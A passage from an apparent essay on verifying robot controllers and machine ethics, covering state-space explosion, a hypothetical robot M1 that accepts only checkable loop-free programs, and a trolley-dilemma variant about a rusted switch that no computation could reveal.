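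A controller does have a finite number of states, but there can still be far too many to check. With only 300 bits of memory, it has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Developers therefore have to limit the check to a small part of the controller or use a simplified model, and the proof then covers only that part or model.

A robot can also reject any program that it can't verify. This isn't an option in the story of the engineer, because the robot would keep an innocent person locked up. But if an operator gives M1 a long program of movement orders, M1 can require a short list without loops instead, which it can check step by step. M1 will reject some harmless programs, which the operator will have to rewrite.

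M1's gaps have a simpler cause than undecidability, and its situation is closer to another of Englert and colleagues' dilemmas. A villain is pulling the lever of a railway switch to send a trolley towards some workers, and the only way to stop her is to shoot her. But the switch has rusted and won't move, so the shot would injure her needlessly. Nobody at the scene knows about the rust, and no amount of computation would reveal it. Someone would have to think of rust as a possibility and then inspect the switch.
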